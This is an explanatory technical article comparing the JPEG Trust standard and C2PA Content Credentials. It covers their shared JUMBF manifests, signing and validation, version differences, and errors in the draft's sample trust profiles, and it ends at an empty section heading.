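# JPEG Trust and C2PA Content Credentials: shared manifests, different scope and ISO status

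## How the JPEG Committee and C2PA came to use the same container, 2019 to 2022

JPEG Trust and Content Credentials both attach a record to a media asset, which is a digital file such as an image, video, audio recording or text, together with its metadata. The record can show where the asset came from and how people or software changed it. JPEG Trust is an international standard, ISO/IEC 21617, and its first part appeared in January 2025, according to JPEG's overview. Content Credentials is the public name for records that follow the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Both systems keep their records in the same container format, JUMBF, and some of the same people worked on both.

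The JPEG Committee, or Joint Photographic Experts Group, developed the JPEG photo format. It is a working group of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, designated ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 29/WG 1, and also answers to the telecommunications standards body ITU-T. It normally meets four times a year. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the camera-software company Truepic announced C2PA, a consortium of companies, on 22 February 2021 (C2PA, 2021). C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a branch of the Linux Foundation that gives companies a legal framework for writing specifications together.

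### The problem both took up

In the summer of 2020, JPEG (2020) described manipulated media as "almost indistinguishable from authentic content to the human eye" and warned of copyright infringement, defamation and social unrest. C2PA (2022) described the same problem when it released the first version of its specification, covering both AI deepfakes and older kinds of manipulation.

People on both sides doubted that software for detecting fakes would be enough. Parsons (2020), in the photo metadata conference talk *An Introduction to the Content Authenticity Initiative*, called detection an arms race and said that detectors at the time had reached 65% accuracy in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public competition. On JPEG's side, where the argument depends less on any one score, *Towards an international standard to establish trust in media production*, by Temmermans, Caldwell and colleagues,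 points out that forensic results are hard to interpret without an expert, and that false alarms help people who want to dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake (the "liar's dividend").

The JPEG Committee and C2PA both turned to provenance. The camera or editing program records what it does as it works, in a form that nobody can alter without detection. This works only for assets whose makers took part, so a photograph without a record may still be authentic.

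### One photograph, step by step

The basic parts are easiest to see in a photograph from a camera that supports C2PA, the example used in version 1.0 of the C2PA specification.

The camera first computes a cryptographic hash of the image file. A hash is a short number calculated from data; SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The camera can't hash the entire file because the record will be stored inside it, so it leaves those bytes out and notes which ones it skipped.

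Next it writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the asset, such as the make of the camera and lens, the action that created the picture, or a thumbnail. One assertion must contain the hash of the image. C2PA calls this a hard binding because it ties the record to those exact bytes.

The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the results in a claim. Finally it signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. With $p$ for the bytes of the photograph outside the record, $H$ for the hash function, $a_1$ to $a_n$ for the assertions and $k$ for the private key, the three steps are

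$$h = H(p), \qquad C = \{H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(C)$$

where $h$ sits inside one of the assertions, $C$ is the claim (which also names the software that made it) and $s$ is the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check $s$ against $C$, but only the holder of $k$ could have produced it.

A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority that that public key belongs to a named holder. Websites are secured with the same kind of document. The checking program, which C2PA calls a validator, follows the chain of issuers until it reaches an authority on its own list. The holder is often not the photographer. Rosenthol, Parsons and colleagues, who first drew up this scheme in *The Content Authenticity Initiative*, expected the holder in many cases to be the company responsible for the camera or the program, partly so that a photographer could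 stay anonymous.

A manifest consists of the assertions, claim and signature. The camera embeds it in the JPEG file using the JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format (JUMBF), a structure of nested, labelled boxes that can sit inside a media file. If the photographer later crops the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a second manifest with its own assertions and signature, and can keep the camera's manifest as the history of the starting image.

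The table gives the outcome of each check when somebody alters the file without using such a program, along with the corresponding failure code from C2PA version 1.0.

| Change after signing | Image hash | Assertion hashes | Signature | Failure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | No match | Match | Valid | assertion.dataHash.mismatch |
| The camera model in an assertion | Match | One fails | Valid | assertion.hashedURI.mismatch |
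| The camera model, plus its hash in the claim | Match | Match | Invalid | claimSignature.mismatch |
| The same, re-signed with the forger's own key | Match | Match | Valid, but from an unknown signer | signingCredential.untrusted |

A forger who changes a pixel could also replace the stored image hash, but that hash is part of an assertion, so replacing it leads to the problem in the second row of the table, then the third and the fourth. Each repair breaks the layer above it, until the forger has only the signer's identity left to forge. The image hash check also fails after harmless changes, such as when a website shrinks or recompresses the photograph, because the bytes differ even though a viewer sees the same picture.

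Two weaknesses remain. First, a signer with an accepted certificate can sign a false statement. C2PA acknowledged this in the fixed list of statements it allowed validators to make, one of which is that the assertions are the signer's own and that nobody has verified their contents. Second, anyone can delete the manifest. C2PA's answer was a "soft binding", a watermark or similarity-based fingerprint that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, but version 1.0 had no approved algorithm for making one.

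### Two projects and a box format

The *JPEG universal metadata box format (JUMBF)* is older than either project. ISO/IEC published it on 26 July 2019 as a general way to embed any type of metadata in box-based JPEG files, and it had no particular connection with fakes.

In November 2019, Adobe, The New York Times Company and Twitter launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI). Adobe's *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2019) gives their aim as "an industry standard for digital content attribution". A white paper followed in August 2020. WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) lists Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and Truepic among the groups involved, along with WITNESS itself, a human rights organisation that works with video. The white paper already includes hashed assertions, a signed claim and a list of trusted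 certificates, so the core of the design is older than C2PA.

The choice of JUMBF also predates C2PA. Parsons, who was at Adobe, listed it among the initiative's core technologies in his 2020 talk, some months before C2PA was founded. One of the initiative's design goals was to invent as little new technology as possible, and JUMBF, an ISO format for boxes of metadata, was already available.

The JPEG Committee started its own work at about the same time. It set up a public group on fake media at its July 2020 meeting, as JPEG's *Fake Media* (2020) records, and published a first draft of the context, use cases and requirements in October. Temmermans and colleagues date the exploration, called JPEG Fake Media, to October. The Committee used "fake" for any manipulated media, whatever the intention, so the term covered retouched wedding pictures as well as political forgeries. The capabilities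 it wanted from a standard included a secure signal that somebody had modified the content, a description of the modification, the source of the content and a check of its integrity. A CAI claim could supply most of these. The Committee also wanted an indication of how likely it is that someone modified an image, and in which region. A signed history doesn't contain a probability, and the CAI had ruled out value judgements about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

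The two efforts were in contact almost from the start. The Committee held its first workshop on fake media online on 15 December 2020, and the programme (JPEG, 2020) includes an introduction to the CAI by Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe, the white paper's first author. Bruce MacCormack, who also co-wrote the white paper, spoke at the second workshop on 25 March 2021 (JPEG, 2021). Rosenthol later chaired C2PA's technical working group. JPEG's list of publications includes a 2024 conference paper about JPEG Trust whose authors include Rosenthol, Frederik Temmermans and the Committee's convenor, Touradj Ebrahimi.

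C2PA merged two specifications, one from the CAI and one from Project Origin, an effort led by Microsoft and the BBC to mark news content so that audiences could check its integrity. From February 2021 the technical work of both groups moved into C2PA, while the groups themselves continued with prototypes, education and promotion. C2PA had a draft ready that September, after eight months, as Adobe's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) notes. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2022.

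In version 1.0, C2PA explained why it had kept JUMBF. It needed a container that could hold several manifests, give each element inside it an address, mark clearly which bytes to hash, and carry data in different formats. JUMBF did all this, worked natively in the JPEG family and was compatible with the box structure of common video files. C2PA had considered using CBOR, a compact binary format for structured data, for the whole manifest, but CBOR is not a container format, so the group would have had to rebuild JUMBF's features itself. Instead, it encoded the claim and most assertions in CBOR and put them in JUMBF boxes. Manifests in this form also fit into PNG, PDF and MP4 files, so C2PA is not limited to JPEG images.

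C2PA relied on parts of JUMBF that the JPEG Committee had not finished. Version 1.0 cites a "forthcoming" amendment for a private field, where C2PA puts random bytes that are included in an assertion's hash. SIGMM Records' *JPEG Column* reports that the Committee met from 17 to 21 January 2022, the week before the release, and had started a second edition of JUMBF with support for CBOR and private content types. Both additions are in ISO/IEC's *JPEG universal metadata box format (JUMBF)* (2023), but its foreword lists them without giving a reason. C2PA's needs probably drove them, given the dates and the people involved.

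### The call for proposals

At that January meeting the Committee released a draft call for proposals on fake media. It planned a first working draft of the standard for January 2023 and a finished international standard for October 2024 (JPEG, 2022), and the standard was finished only a few months after that date. The Committee held three more online workshops in 2022, in January, April and June. It held them jointly with a parallel exploration of non-fungible tokens (blockchain certificates for digital property) because it had found that the two subjects needed much the same technology.

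The JPEG Committee issued the final call for proposals at its April meeting. It asked for technology for "secure and reliable annotation of media asset creation and modifications", covering both good-faith and malicious cases. A proposal had to meet only one of the listed requirements to qualify. Expressions of interest were due on 20 July and proposals on 19 October (JPEG, 2022). The committee had received six pre-registrations by its July meeting (JPEG, 2022).

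C2PA responded by submitting its specification, which JPEG (2022) listed first among six submissions after its October meeting, as "Adobe/C2PA: C2PA Specification". Huawei offered a system for provenance and rights management, and Sony a method for tracking provenance and signing data. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the research centre imec proposed to record an asset's revision history by breaking the asset into parts. The other two submissions came from UPC, a university in Barcelona, and Newcastle University. The Committee said that it would combine the best elements of all six. In January 2023 it finished the evaluation and, as JPEG (2023) announced, began the process for a new standard. It chose the name JPEG Trust over Fake Media, partly because so many of the edits the standard had to describe are legitimate.

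The Committee built on C2PA's structure, but its reasons are harder to establish. The public announcements contain no scores or ranking of the proposals. In the fullest account, Temmermans and colleagues write that the standard would draw on "several elements of the various proposals as well as the JPEG ecosystem", but they do not say which elements came from which proposal. All five authors belonged to the Committee and took part in the work, and Temmermans's institutions had submitted one of the six proposals, so this is a diplomatic account written by insiders.

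The circumstances suggest some reasons. The Committee had sorted its requirements into three groups: descriptions of how an asset was made and changed, ways to embed or refer to those descriptions, and a model for authenticity, integrity and trust. C2PA 1.0 addressed all three, and it was already published and backed by several large companies. It also stored its manifests in JUMBF, the Committee's own box format, which would have suited a committee that wanted its new standard to fit the JPEG formats already in use.

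## How JPEG Trust reuses C2PA manifests, 2023 to 2026

The JPEG Committee wrote JPEG Trust while C2PA was still revising the format that the standard builds on. C2PA released versions 1.3, 1.4 and 2.0 between April 2023 and January 2024, and its version history describes 2.0 as "a significant departure from previous versions". The first edition of JPEG Trust, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust — Part 1* (2025), appeared a year later. It doesn't include C2PA's specification in its normative references (the documents that an implementer must also follow), and it covers the relationship in a non-binding annex. The edition probably follows a 1.x version of C2PA, because it has clauses on actors and on verifiable credentials (signed digital proofs of identity), and C2PA removed its own material on both in 2.0.

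ISO/IEC's full draft of JPEG Trust's second edition, dated 8 August 2025, lists C2PA 2.1, from September 2024, as a normative reference. The final text may differ, since ISO/IEC recorded the edition at proof stage on 17 February 2026 and JPEG's overview describes it as still under development.

The draft defines 46 terms and cites C2PA's specification as the source for 11 of them, including assertion, claim and hard binding. It also repeats C2PA's reasons for choosing JUMBF almost word for word.

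### Inside a JPEG file

A JPEG file is a sequence of segments, each of which begins with a marker. JPEG Trust stores its record in segments of the type APP11. A segment has a two-byte length field, so it can't be longer than 65,535 bytes (64K), and a record of 200,000 bytes needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{200{,}000}{65{,}535} \right\rceil = 4$$

segments. The original JPEG format lets programs write these in any order, with other segments in between. ISO/IEC's draft requires them to be in sequence with nothing between them.

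The image hash has to leave out the record's own bytes, so keeping the record unbroken also means the hash needs only one gap for it. C2PA recommends a single gap where possible, because an attacker could insert data into gaps. In the draft's example of a camera photograph, the gap starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so the hash covers everything before it and everything from byte 14,173 onwards.

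The camera needs the position and length of this gap before it signs, but the exact length of the record isn't known until after signing. C2PA therefore has the camera reserve space by first writing a record with a blank hash, a blank signature and some padding (C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes for the signature), and putting it in the file. The camera then measures where the record begins and ends, fills in the real values and shrinks the padding to keep the total length the same.

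A program that reads the file joins the segments back together and gets one outer box. The layout inside is C2PA's. Here the labels are on the left and the four-letter type codes in the middle:

```
c2pa                        c2pa   trust record
├── urn:c2pa:F9168C5E-...   c2md   Trust Declaration
│   ├── c2pa.assertions     c2as
│   │   ├── c2pa.hash.data
│   │   └── c2pa.actions.v2
│   ├── c2pa.claim.v2       c2cl
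│   └── c2pa.signature      c2cs
└── urn:c2pa:...            c2ma   Trust Manifest
    └── (the same three parts)
```

Each type code is short for a longer identifier. Both specifications give the outer box the label "c2pa" and the identifier 63327061-0011-0010-8000-00AA00389B71, whose first eight digits are the ASCII codes for "c2pa" in hexadecimal. The name of each manifest is a URN, a permanent name that doesn't depend on where the file is, made up of "urn:c2pa:" and a random number. The draft prints the same four sample names as C2PA. When the record is in a separate file, a web server has to deliver it with the media type application/c2pa. Software that looks for Content Credentials in an ordinary JPEG file will therefore find a JPEG Trust record, even if the software wasn't written with JPEG Trust in mind.

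### Two vocabularies

The two specifications use different words for many of the same things. Annex E of ISO/IEC's draft matches them up:

| C2PA | JPEG Trust |
|---|---|
| C2PA Manifest Store | trust record |
| C2PA Manifest | Trust Manifest |
| first manifest in the store | Trust Declaration |
| asset | media asset |
| digital content | media asset content |
| provenance | media asset provenance |

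Under the same annex, all C2PA 2.1 boxes are also JPEG Trust boxes unless otherwise specified, and "can be used interchangeably". However, new boxes defined by the JPEG Committee don't become C2PA boxes. The row on the Trust Declaration is also only an approximate match, since C2PA's first manifest can hold many kinds of assertion, while a Trust Declaration holds exactly two.

### What JPEG Trust adds

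A program can write a Trust Declaration only when it creates the asset, and the declaration always comes first in the record. It has two assertions. One is the hard binding, and the other contains a single action, `c2pa.created`, with the time of creation and a code for the kind of source (a camera, a software tool, a human or generative AI). The code for a picture made from scratch by an AI model is `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`.

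To also record the place or the photographer's name, a camera has to write a second manifest. In the draft's camera example, a declaration is followed by a manifest that names the photographer as Julie Smith and gives coordinates in Beijing. This second manifest lists no action, although C2PA has required a "created" or "opened" action in every standard manifest since version 2.1. The example may be abbreviated, but a developer who copied it exactly would break that rule.

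The draft also explains how to embed a record in other JPEG formats. JPEG 2000 has its own box structure, and the record goes into a single JUMBF box anywhere in the file, preferably near the beginning. JPEG XS works the same way. JPEG XL files can be stored with or without boxes, and only those with boxes can hold a record. C2PA added support for JPEG XL in version 2.1, so the draft's support for that format no longer goes beyond C2PA.

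Three new assertions have labels beginning with "jpt". `jpt.report` stores a trust report, the result of checking the asset against somebody's rules, and `jpt.rights` stores licence terms. `jpt.mod-extent` records how far an image differs from a reference version. The draft names two measures for this, root mean square error and peak signal-to-noise ratio. For an image with $N$ pixels and brightness values from 0 to 255, where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values of pixel $i$ in the two versions, their usual definitions are

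$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

RMSE and PSNR both average error over the whole image, which limits their use for detecting manipulation. Changing a patch of 50 by 50 pixels in a one-megapixel picture by 50 brightness levels, enough to blot out a small face, gives an RMSE of 2.5 and a PSNR of about 40 decibels. Faint noise across the entire picture can give the same score. The assertion has three optional fields, for the name of the measure, the score and a yes-or-no result. None of them identifies the reference version, so somebody who doesn't have that version cannot check the score. This falls well short of the likelihood and region of manipulation that the Committee asked for in 2020. An editing program can state the region as part of an action, but this helps only if the program records the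 edit accurately.

JPEG Trust also lets a program encrypt an assertion, using an existing JPEG standard for privacy and security (ISO/IEC 19566-4). The program encrypts the assertion's box and places the result in a protection box, with the information an authorised reader needs to decrypt it. It then lists the hash of the protection box in the claim, so anyone can check that the encrypted data is intact without decrypting it. The protection box can keep the original label, which reveals what kind of information is inside, or use the neutral label `jpt.protected_assertion`. The draft forbids encrypting hard bindings and actions, because without them nobody could connect the record to the picture or see what had happened to it. JPEG Trust also allows redaction, C2PA's own method for sensitive information, in which a later program removes the assertion and notes the removal in its claim.

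### Names and rights

C2PA stopped treating people and organisations as actors in version 2.0. According to C2PA's version history, the release added a default list of trusted certificates for hardware and software, and removed verifiable credentials, named people in assertion metadata, and the assertion on AI training and data mining. A C2PA 2.x claim on its own can show which camera or program signed a photograph, but it has no built-in way to record a verified photographer's identity.

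JPEG Trust's second edition covers intellectual property rights, so it needs a place to record who is claiming them. The ISO/IEC draft recommends an identity assertion for attribution and presents the one from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) as one option. CAWG publishes specifications for assertions about identity, metadata and AI training.

CAWG's identity assertion adds a second signature inside the manifest. The photographer, or a service acting for them, signs a short list of hashes of other assertions, one of which must be the hard binding. In the notation used earlier for the camera's signature, with $a_1$ for the hard binding, $a_2$ for an assertion with the caption and copyright notice, and $k'$ for the photographer's own key, the second signature is

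$$s' = \mathrm{Sign}_{k'}\big(H(a_1),\, H(a_2),\, \text{role}\big)$$

where the role can be creator, publisher or contributor. The camera or editing program then includes the identity assertion in its own claim and signs that as usual. Since $a_1$ contains the hash of the image, nobody can move the photographer's signature to a different picture without detection. Photographers who don't have a certificate can use an identity service that checks their documents and signs on their behalf.

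The draft uses an Agence France-Presse photograph of Emmanuel Macron's televised New Year address on 31 December 2020 to show how assertions link to one another. The metadata assertion names the photographer, Stéphane de Sakutin, and points to an identity assertion for him. Its rights field points to a `jpt.rights` assertion, which uses ODRL, a standard machine-readable language for permissions and duties. Another example splits royalties 75 to 25 between a photographer and an editor. The draft recommends linking to terms that change often instead of embedding their text.

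CAWG's training assertion restores another feature that C2PA removed. In the draft's example, the owner allows AI training in general, forbids generative AI training, and allows data mining only with permission. The data mining entry can point to the `jpt.rights` assertion for details.

### Reading the additions with C2PA software

Annex E describes the Trust Declaration and the additional file formats as "compatible" with C2PA's specification. One basis for this is that both specifications require programs to skip any box whose type they don't recognise. According to C2PA 2.1, this leaves room for custom extensions and future boxes.

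The rule matters less than one might expect, because most of JPEG Trust's additions are not unknown boxes. The new assertions are in ordinary JSON, CBOR or embedded-file boxes, which C2PA programs recognise, and only their labels are new. C2PA accepts labels from outside organisations. Version 2.3 does require them to begin with an Internet domain name, so `jpt.rights` should strictly be something like `org.jpeg.rights`, but no standard failure code covers this. A C2PA 2.3 validator with no JPEG Trust or CAWG features would treat the additions as follows:

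| Addition | What the validator checks | What it doesn't find out |
|---|---|---|
| `jpt.rights`, `jpt.mod-extent`, `jpt.report` | The assertion matches its hash in the claim | The licence terms, score or report |
| Encrypted assertion | The protection box matches its hash | The hidden content |
| CAWG identity assertion | The assertion matches its hash | Whether the photographer's own signature is valid |
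| Record inside a JPEG 2000 file | Nothing | That there is a record |

A program can ignore the first three additions without causing a valid manifest to fail. But a program that can only check whether a licence has been altered won't follow that licence's ban on AI training.

According to Annex E, C2PA doesn't cover embedding in JPEG 2000, so a C2PA validator has no standard location to search inside the file. It would probably report no Content Credentials, even though it could read every box in the record. Publishers can get around this by storing a copy of the record next to the image under the same file name with the extension .c2pa, because C2PA validators should look there when they find nothing embedded.

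The Trust Declaration has its own box type, c2md, which C2PA 2.1 and 2.3 both name and require programs to accept as a standard manifest. Without this requirement, a validator following the skip rule would find no provenance in a camera's photograph whose only manifest was a Trust Declaration. Annex E's statement that the box is not part of C2PA's specification is therefore not quite right. C2PA's list of changes for 2.1 includes "missing compatibility support for JPEG Trust", which probably refers to this requirement.

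The validator then proceeds as usual. The declaration has the one hard binding and the "created" action that C2PA requires. It is the only manifest, so it is also the last, and C2PA checks the image against the last manifest in the record. If nobody has altered the photograph and the signer's certificate is valid and on the validator's list, the results include:

- `signingCredential.trusted` and `claimSignature.validated` for the signature
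- `assertion.hashedURI.match` for each of the two assertions
- `assertion.dataHash.match` for the image

An ordinary manifest with the same two assertions as a Trust Declaration would give the same validation results. None of the standard codes in C2PA 2.3 identifies a Trust Declaration, so the validator can read the contents but can't report that they come from this minimal kind of manifest.

The clause in C2PA's specification that requires programs to accept the c2md type also forbids them to create it. A camera that writes a Trust Declaration, which uses this type, therefore violates the specification, even though C2PA validators will accept its photographs. Camera makers can avoid this conflict because the declaration is optional in JPEG Trust, and an ordinary manifest, of type c2ma, can hold the same two assertions.

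### The version gap

Under ISO's rules, when a standard cites a particular edition of another document, only that edition applies. This gives developers a fixed text, and C2PA can't change an ISO standard by publishing a new version of its own specification. But C2PA's later changes don't apply to the ISO standard until ISO revises it. C2PA released 2.2 in May 2025, three months before the draft, and 2.3 in December. imgkey's *c2pa manifest structure*, an anonymous technical guide, lists 2.4 as the current version.

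The draft doesn't strictly follow C2PA 2.1. It defines `jpt.report` as an embedded data assertion, a type that version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification lists among its changes as the replacement for an older structure. In other places the draft is behind 2.1. For example, it recommends adding a pointer to the embedded record in the file's other metadata, but C2PA 2.1 had already limited such pointers to records stored elsewhere.

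Most changes of this kind do little harm, because when C2PA retires a feature, its usual policy is that programs stop writing it but should still read it. Time-stamp manifests are an exception. A time-stamp is a signed statement by an independent service that a signature existed at a certain time. A camera without an Internet connection can't obtain one, so C2PA 2.1 let another program add it later in a separate manifest, and ISO/IEC's draft still allows this. C2PA 2.2 moved late time-stamps into a new assertion, and C2PA 2.3 instructs programs not to read the old manifests.

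The effect may take years to appear. Suppose a camera's certificate expires in 2028 and somebody checks one of the camera's photographs in 2030. A program that follows 2.1 uses the time-stamp to confirm that the camera signed while the certificate was in force, and accepts the manifest. A program that follows 2.3 ignores the time-stamp and checks the certificate against the current date, so it no longer treats the manifest as valid.

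Newer files can also fail validation in older programs. Since version 2.2, C2PA has let the image hash for box-based files exclude selected byte ranges. A JPEG Trust program built strictly on 2.1 might ignore the new field, hash those bytes anyway and report a mismatch for an unaltered image.

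## Trust profiles and reports compared with C2PA validation, 2025 to 2026

A C2PA validator checks a record against C2PA's fixed rules. A JPEG Trust program makes the same checks, then applies a second set of rules that any user, such as a newsroom or a government, can write.

### How C2PA validates a file

The validator starts with the active manifest, C2PA's name for the last one in the file. C2PA's specification then sets out these checks:

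1. The validator checks the claim's signature.
2. It looks for a time-stamp. Without a good one, the certificate must still be in force now.
3. It checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, for instance because somebody stole the key.
4. It checks the assertions against their hashes in the claim, then the earlier manifests of any material that went into the asset.
5. It checks the asset against the hard binding.

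The Pixel 10 can time-stamp photographs taken offline because it issues its own time-stamps (Google, 2025). The phone has a protected clock, separate from the one its owner can set. This clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on.

The validator must also determine whether to accept the signer. It accepts certificate authorities on the C2PA Trust List, which covers the makers of signing hardware and software. A separate list covers time-stamp services. C2PA runs both lists under its conformance programme and admits certificate authorities that meet its certificate policy (C2PA, 2025). The programme also rates the security of products that create Content Credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, announced that the Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest rating at the time.

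C2PA's open-source Rust library classifies a record as invalid, valid or trusted, according to *ValidationState* on docs.rs. "Valid" means that the record is well formed and passes the cryptographic checks. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also leads back to an accepted authority. A photograph signed by a forger with a homemade certificate can therefore be valid but not trusted.

Even a trusted result doesn't make the signed statements true. The photographer may have staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen. Google Messages began showing Content Credentials on Android in 2026. In *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, Sood (2026) warns that the feature shows a file's history but not whether the file is real or fake.

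### From indicators to a report

ISO/IEC's August 2025 draft of JPEG Trust divides the work into two phases. In the first, someone writes a trust profile, which can happen long before the asset exists. In the second, a program extracts trust indicators from the asset, applies the profile to them and issues a trust report.

A trust indicator can be almost any fact about the asset, such as its width, the exposure time or the name on the signer's certificate. The draft doesn't require any of them. The program collects them in a trust indicator set, written in JSON-LD, a text format that links each term to a definition so two organisations can use the same word differently without confusion. The set has separate fields for the Trust Declaration, the other manifests, ordinary metadata and the content.

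The set also includes the results of C2PA's checks. For each manifest, the program records a code for the signature and one for each assertion. For the active manifest, it also records a code for the hard binding. If the program has checked the certificate against a trust list, it records the outcome and the list's address. A profile can therefore require the C2PA Trust List, another list, or none.

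A profile can also name the signers it accepts. One of the draft's examples accepts two certificate issuers, "Alice's Trust Services" in the United States and one in Ukraine. It checks only the issuer's name and country, which is weak because anybody can set up an authority with the same name. A safer rule would also require a successful check against a trust list. The example also compares the certificate's expiry date with today's date, so it would reject an old photograph that a C2PA validator still accepts because of its time-stamp.

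An AI detector's score can also be an indicator. The draft's sample data includes an `aigc_probability` field with the value 0.95. Such a field can hold the likelihood of manipulation that the JPEG Committee asked for in 2020. The draft doesn't specify a detector or a threshold, so the profile's author has to choose both.

The profile is a text file of rules. Each rule has a formula and the sentences to print for each possible result, in as many languages as the author likes. The formulas use json-formula, a language similar to spreadsheet formulas, and can produce a yes or no, a number, some text or a link. The program adds each result to the indicator set, so later formulas can use it. With $I$ for the original set and $f_j$ for the formula in rule $j$, the result of that rule is

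$$r_j = f_j(I, r_1, \dots, r_{j-1})$$

The draft reserves four names for overall results: compliance (yes or no), a score from 0 to 1, a label and a summary. It leaves the profile's author to decide how to calculate each. An asset can comply without being trustworthy in general. For example, an image complies with the draft's generative AI profile only if its record shows that an AI model made it, whereas a photo agency would probably want the reverse.

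The trust report lists the results and their sentences, along with the profile's name, issuer, date and version, so readers can see whose rules produced it. The report doesn't have to identify the asset. The draft recommends storing the asset's hash in the indicator set, but the hash appears in the report only if the profile's author includes it. A separate report could therefore be matched to the wrong asset. Signing the report back into the file, as an assertion in a new manifest, avoids this problem and shows who vouches for the result.

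A file without manifests still gets a JPEG Trust report. Its indicator set has an empty list of manifests, and the draft treats their absence as an indicator. A C2PA validator has nothing to check in such a file, but a JPEG Trust profile could use the file's metadata or a detector's score.

### Working through the draft's camera profile

The ISO/IEC draft includes an "Experimental Camera Profile" for its sample photograph from Beijing, which has a Trust Declaration and one other manifest. The profile and photograph are illustrations that ISO may correct before publication, but they show how easily a profile can contain errors.

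One rule tests where the photographer took the picture. For latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, it prints that the image was taken "inside of China" if

$$20 < \varphi < 50 \quad \text{and} \quad 80 < \lambda < 120$$

and "outside of China" otherwise. The results for four cities are:

| City | Latitude and longitude | In China? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 39.9° N, 116.4° E | Yes | Inside |
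| Shanghai | 31.2° N, 121.5° E | Yes | Outside |
| Ulaanbaatar | 47.9° N, 106.9° E | No | Inside |
| Hanoi | 21.0° N, 105.8° E | No | Inside |

A larger rectangle wouldn't solve this, since one that covered all of China would also cover Seoul. The rule's author knew the test was rough, because the rule's description calls the location "approximate". But trust reports don't include descriptions, so the reader sees the statement without that caveat.

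Another rule is supposed to detect later edits:

```
contains(keys(@), "declaration") && !contains(keys(@), "manifest")
```

The formula returns "true" if the set has a field called "declaration" and no field called "manifest". But the field is called "manifests" in both the sample data and the draft's rules for building a set, so the second condition is always met and any asset with a Trust Declaration passes. The sample report includes the sentence "No modifications took place after it was created", and would include it even if somebody had cropped the photograph and recorded the crop in a new manifest.

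Correcting the spelling would create a different error. The sample photograph would fail, and the report would describe it as modified, although its extra manifest only adds the photographer's name and the location. A sound rule would check the manifests for editing actions. A fragment in the draft does this for cropping and resizing, but it contains the same misspelling.

The misspelling matters more in the draft's profile for files without manifests, which checks for "manifest" or "declaration". An ordinary photograph with Content Credentials has manifests but no Trust Declaration, so the report would wrongly state that it has no Trust Manifests. Correcting the spelling isn't enough here either, because the field is present even when the list is empty.

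The camera profile also reads most of its data from the manifest at position 0. The draft tells programs to list manifests in the order they have in the file, but a note describes position 0 as the active manifest, which comes last in the file. Both can be true only if there is a single manifest in the list. Suppose a newsroom signs the camera report back into the photograph and runs the profile again:

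- If the program keeps the file's order, position 0 is the camera's manifest. It is no longer active and has no hard-binding result, so the report states that the content "has been modified".
- If the program puts the active manifest at position 0, it finds the newsroom's manifest, which has no coordinates. The report then places the photograph outside China.

In both cases the picture itself is unchanged.

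The most serious gap is that the camera profile doesn't check the signature or the signer. A forger could sign an AI-generated picture with a homemade certificate, enter coordinates in Beijing and get the same clean report as the sample photograph. C2PA's validator would at least flag the signer as untrusted. A trust report based on a careless profile can therefore lose protection that C2PA validation already provides.

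Part 2 of JPEG Trust, on trust profiles and reports, should make good profiles easier to write. According to JPEG (2025), its draft adds templates, reusable snippets, "dynamic metadata blocks" and example profiles for various uses, and existing profiles will continue to work. The snippets are probably the most useful addition, because a newsroom could copy a tested rule for detecting edits and write only the parts that reflect its own policy. But an error in a popular snippet would also spread, so authors will need to test their profiles on sample files. The reference software and dataset that the Committee has drafted as Part 4 could help.

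### The indicator set and crJSON

C2PA now has a format similar to the trust indicator set. It is called crJSON, accompanies version 2.4 of the main specification, and presents a file's manifests and validation results as readable JSON. The two formats differ in several ways:

| | Trust indicator set | crJSON |
|---|---|---|
| Order of manifests | As in the file | Active manifest first |
| Trust Declaration | Separate field | No separate field |
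| Validation results | One code per item | Lists of successes, failures and other information |
| Time-stamp details | No set field | Time and certificate of the time-stamp service |
| Other metadata and detector scores | Separate fields | No set field |

Many field names differ too. For example, the end of a certificate's validity is `not_after` in ISO/IEC's draft and `notAfter` in crJSON, so a profile written for one format won't run on the other without changes.

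C2PA almost certainly adapted part of JPEG Trust's text. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* doesn't mention JPEG Trust, but whole passages match Annex A of its August 2025 draft, with "crJSON" in place of "Trust Indicator Set". Both documents use the same test certificate and the same sample claim for a "MIPAMS test image", with identical hashes. MIPAMS is a media-protection system from UPC, the Barcelona university that answered the JPEG Committee's call for proposals in 2022, so the example probably came from the JPEG side. The sample validation times in crJSON are from March 2026, seven months after the draft. C2PA also lists "profile evaluation" among the purposes of crJSON, which is what the indicator set is for. Both texts may instead derive from an older shared draft, since some of the same people worked on both standards.

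C2PA fixed the ordering problem by telling programs to reverse the order of manifests in the file, so that the active manifest is at position 0. Adobe has written a crJSON exporter for C2PA's Rust library, and *c2pa 0.83.0* on docs.rs includes it. A developer of JPEG Trust software could take most of the record-based indicators from the exporter's output, rename the fields, and add the metadata and detector scores.

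### False images with valid signatures

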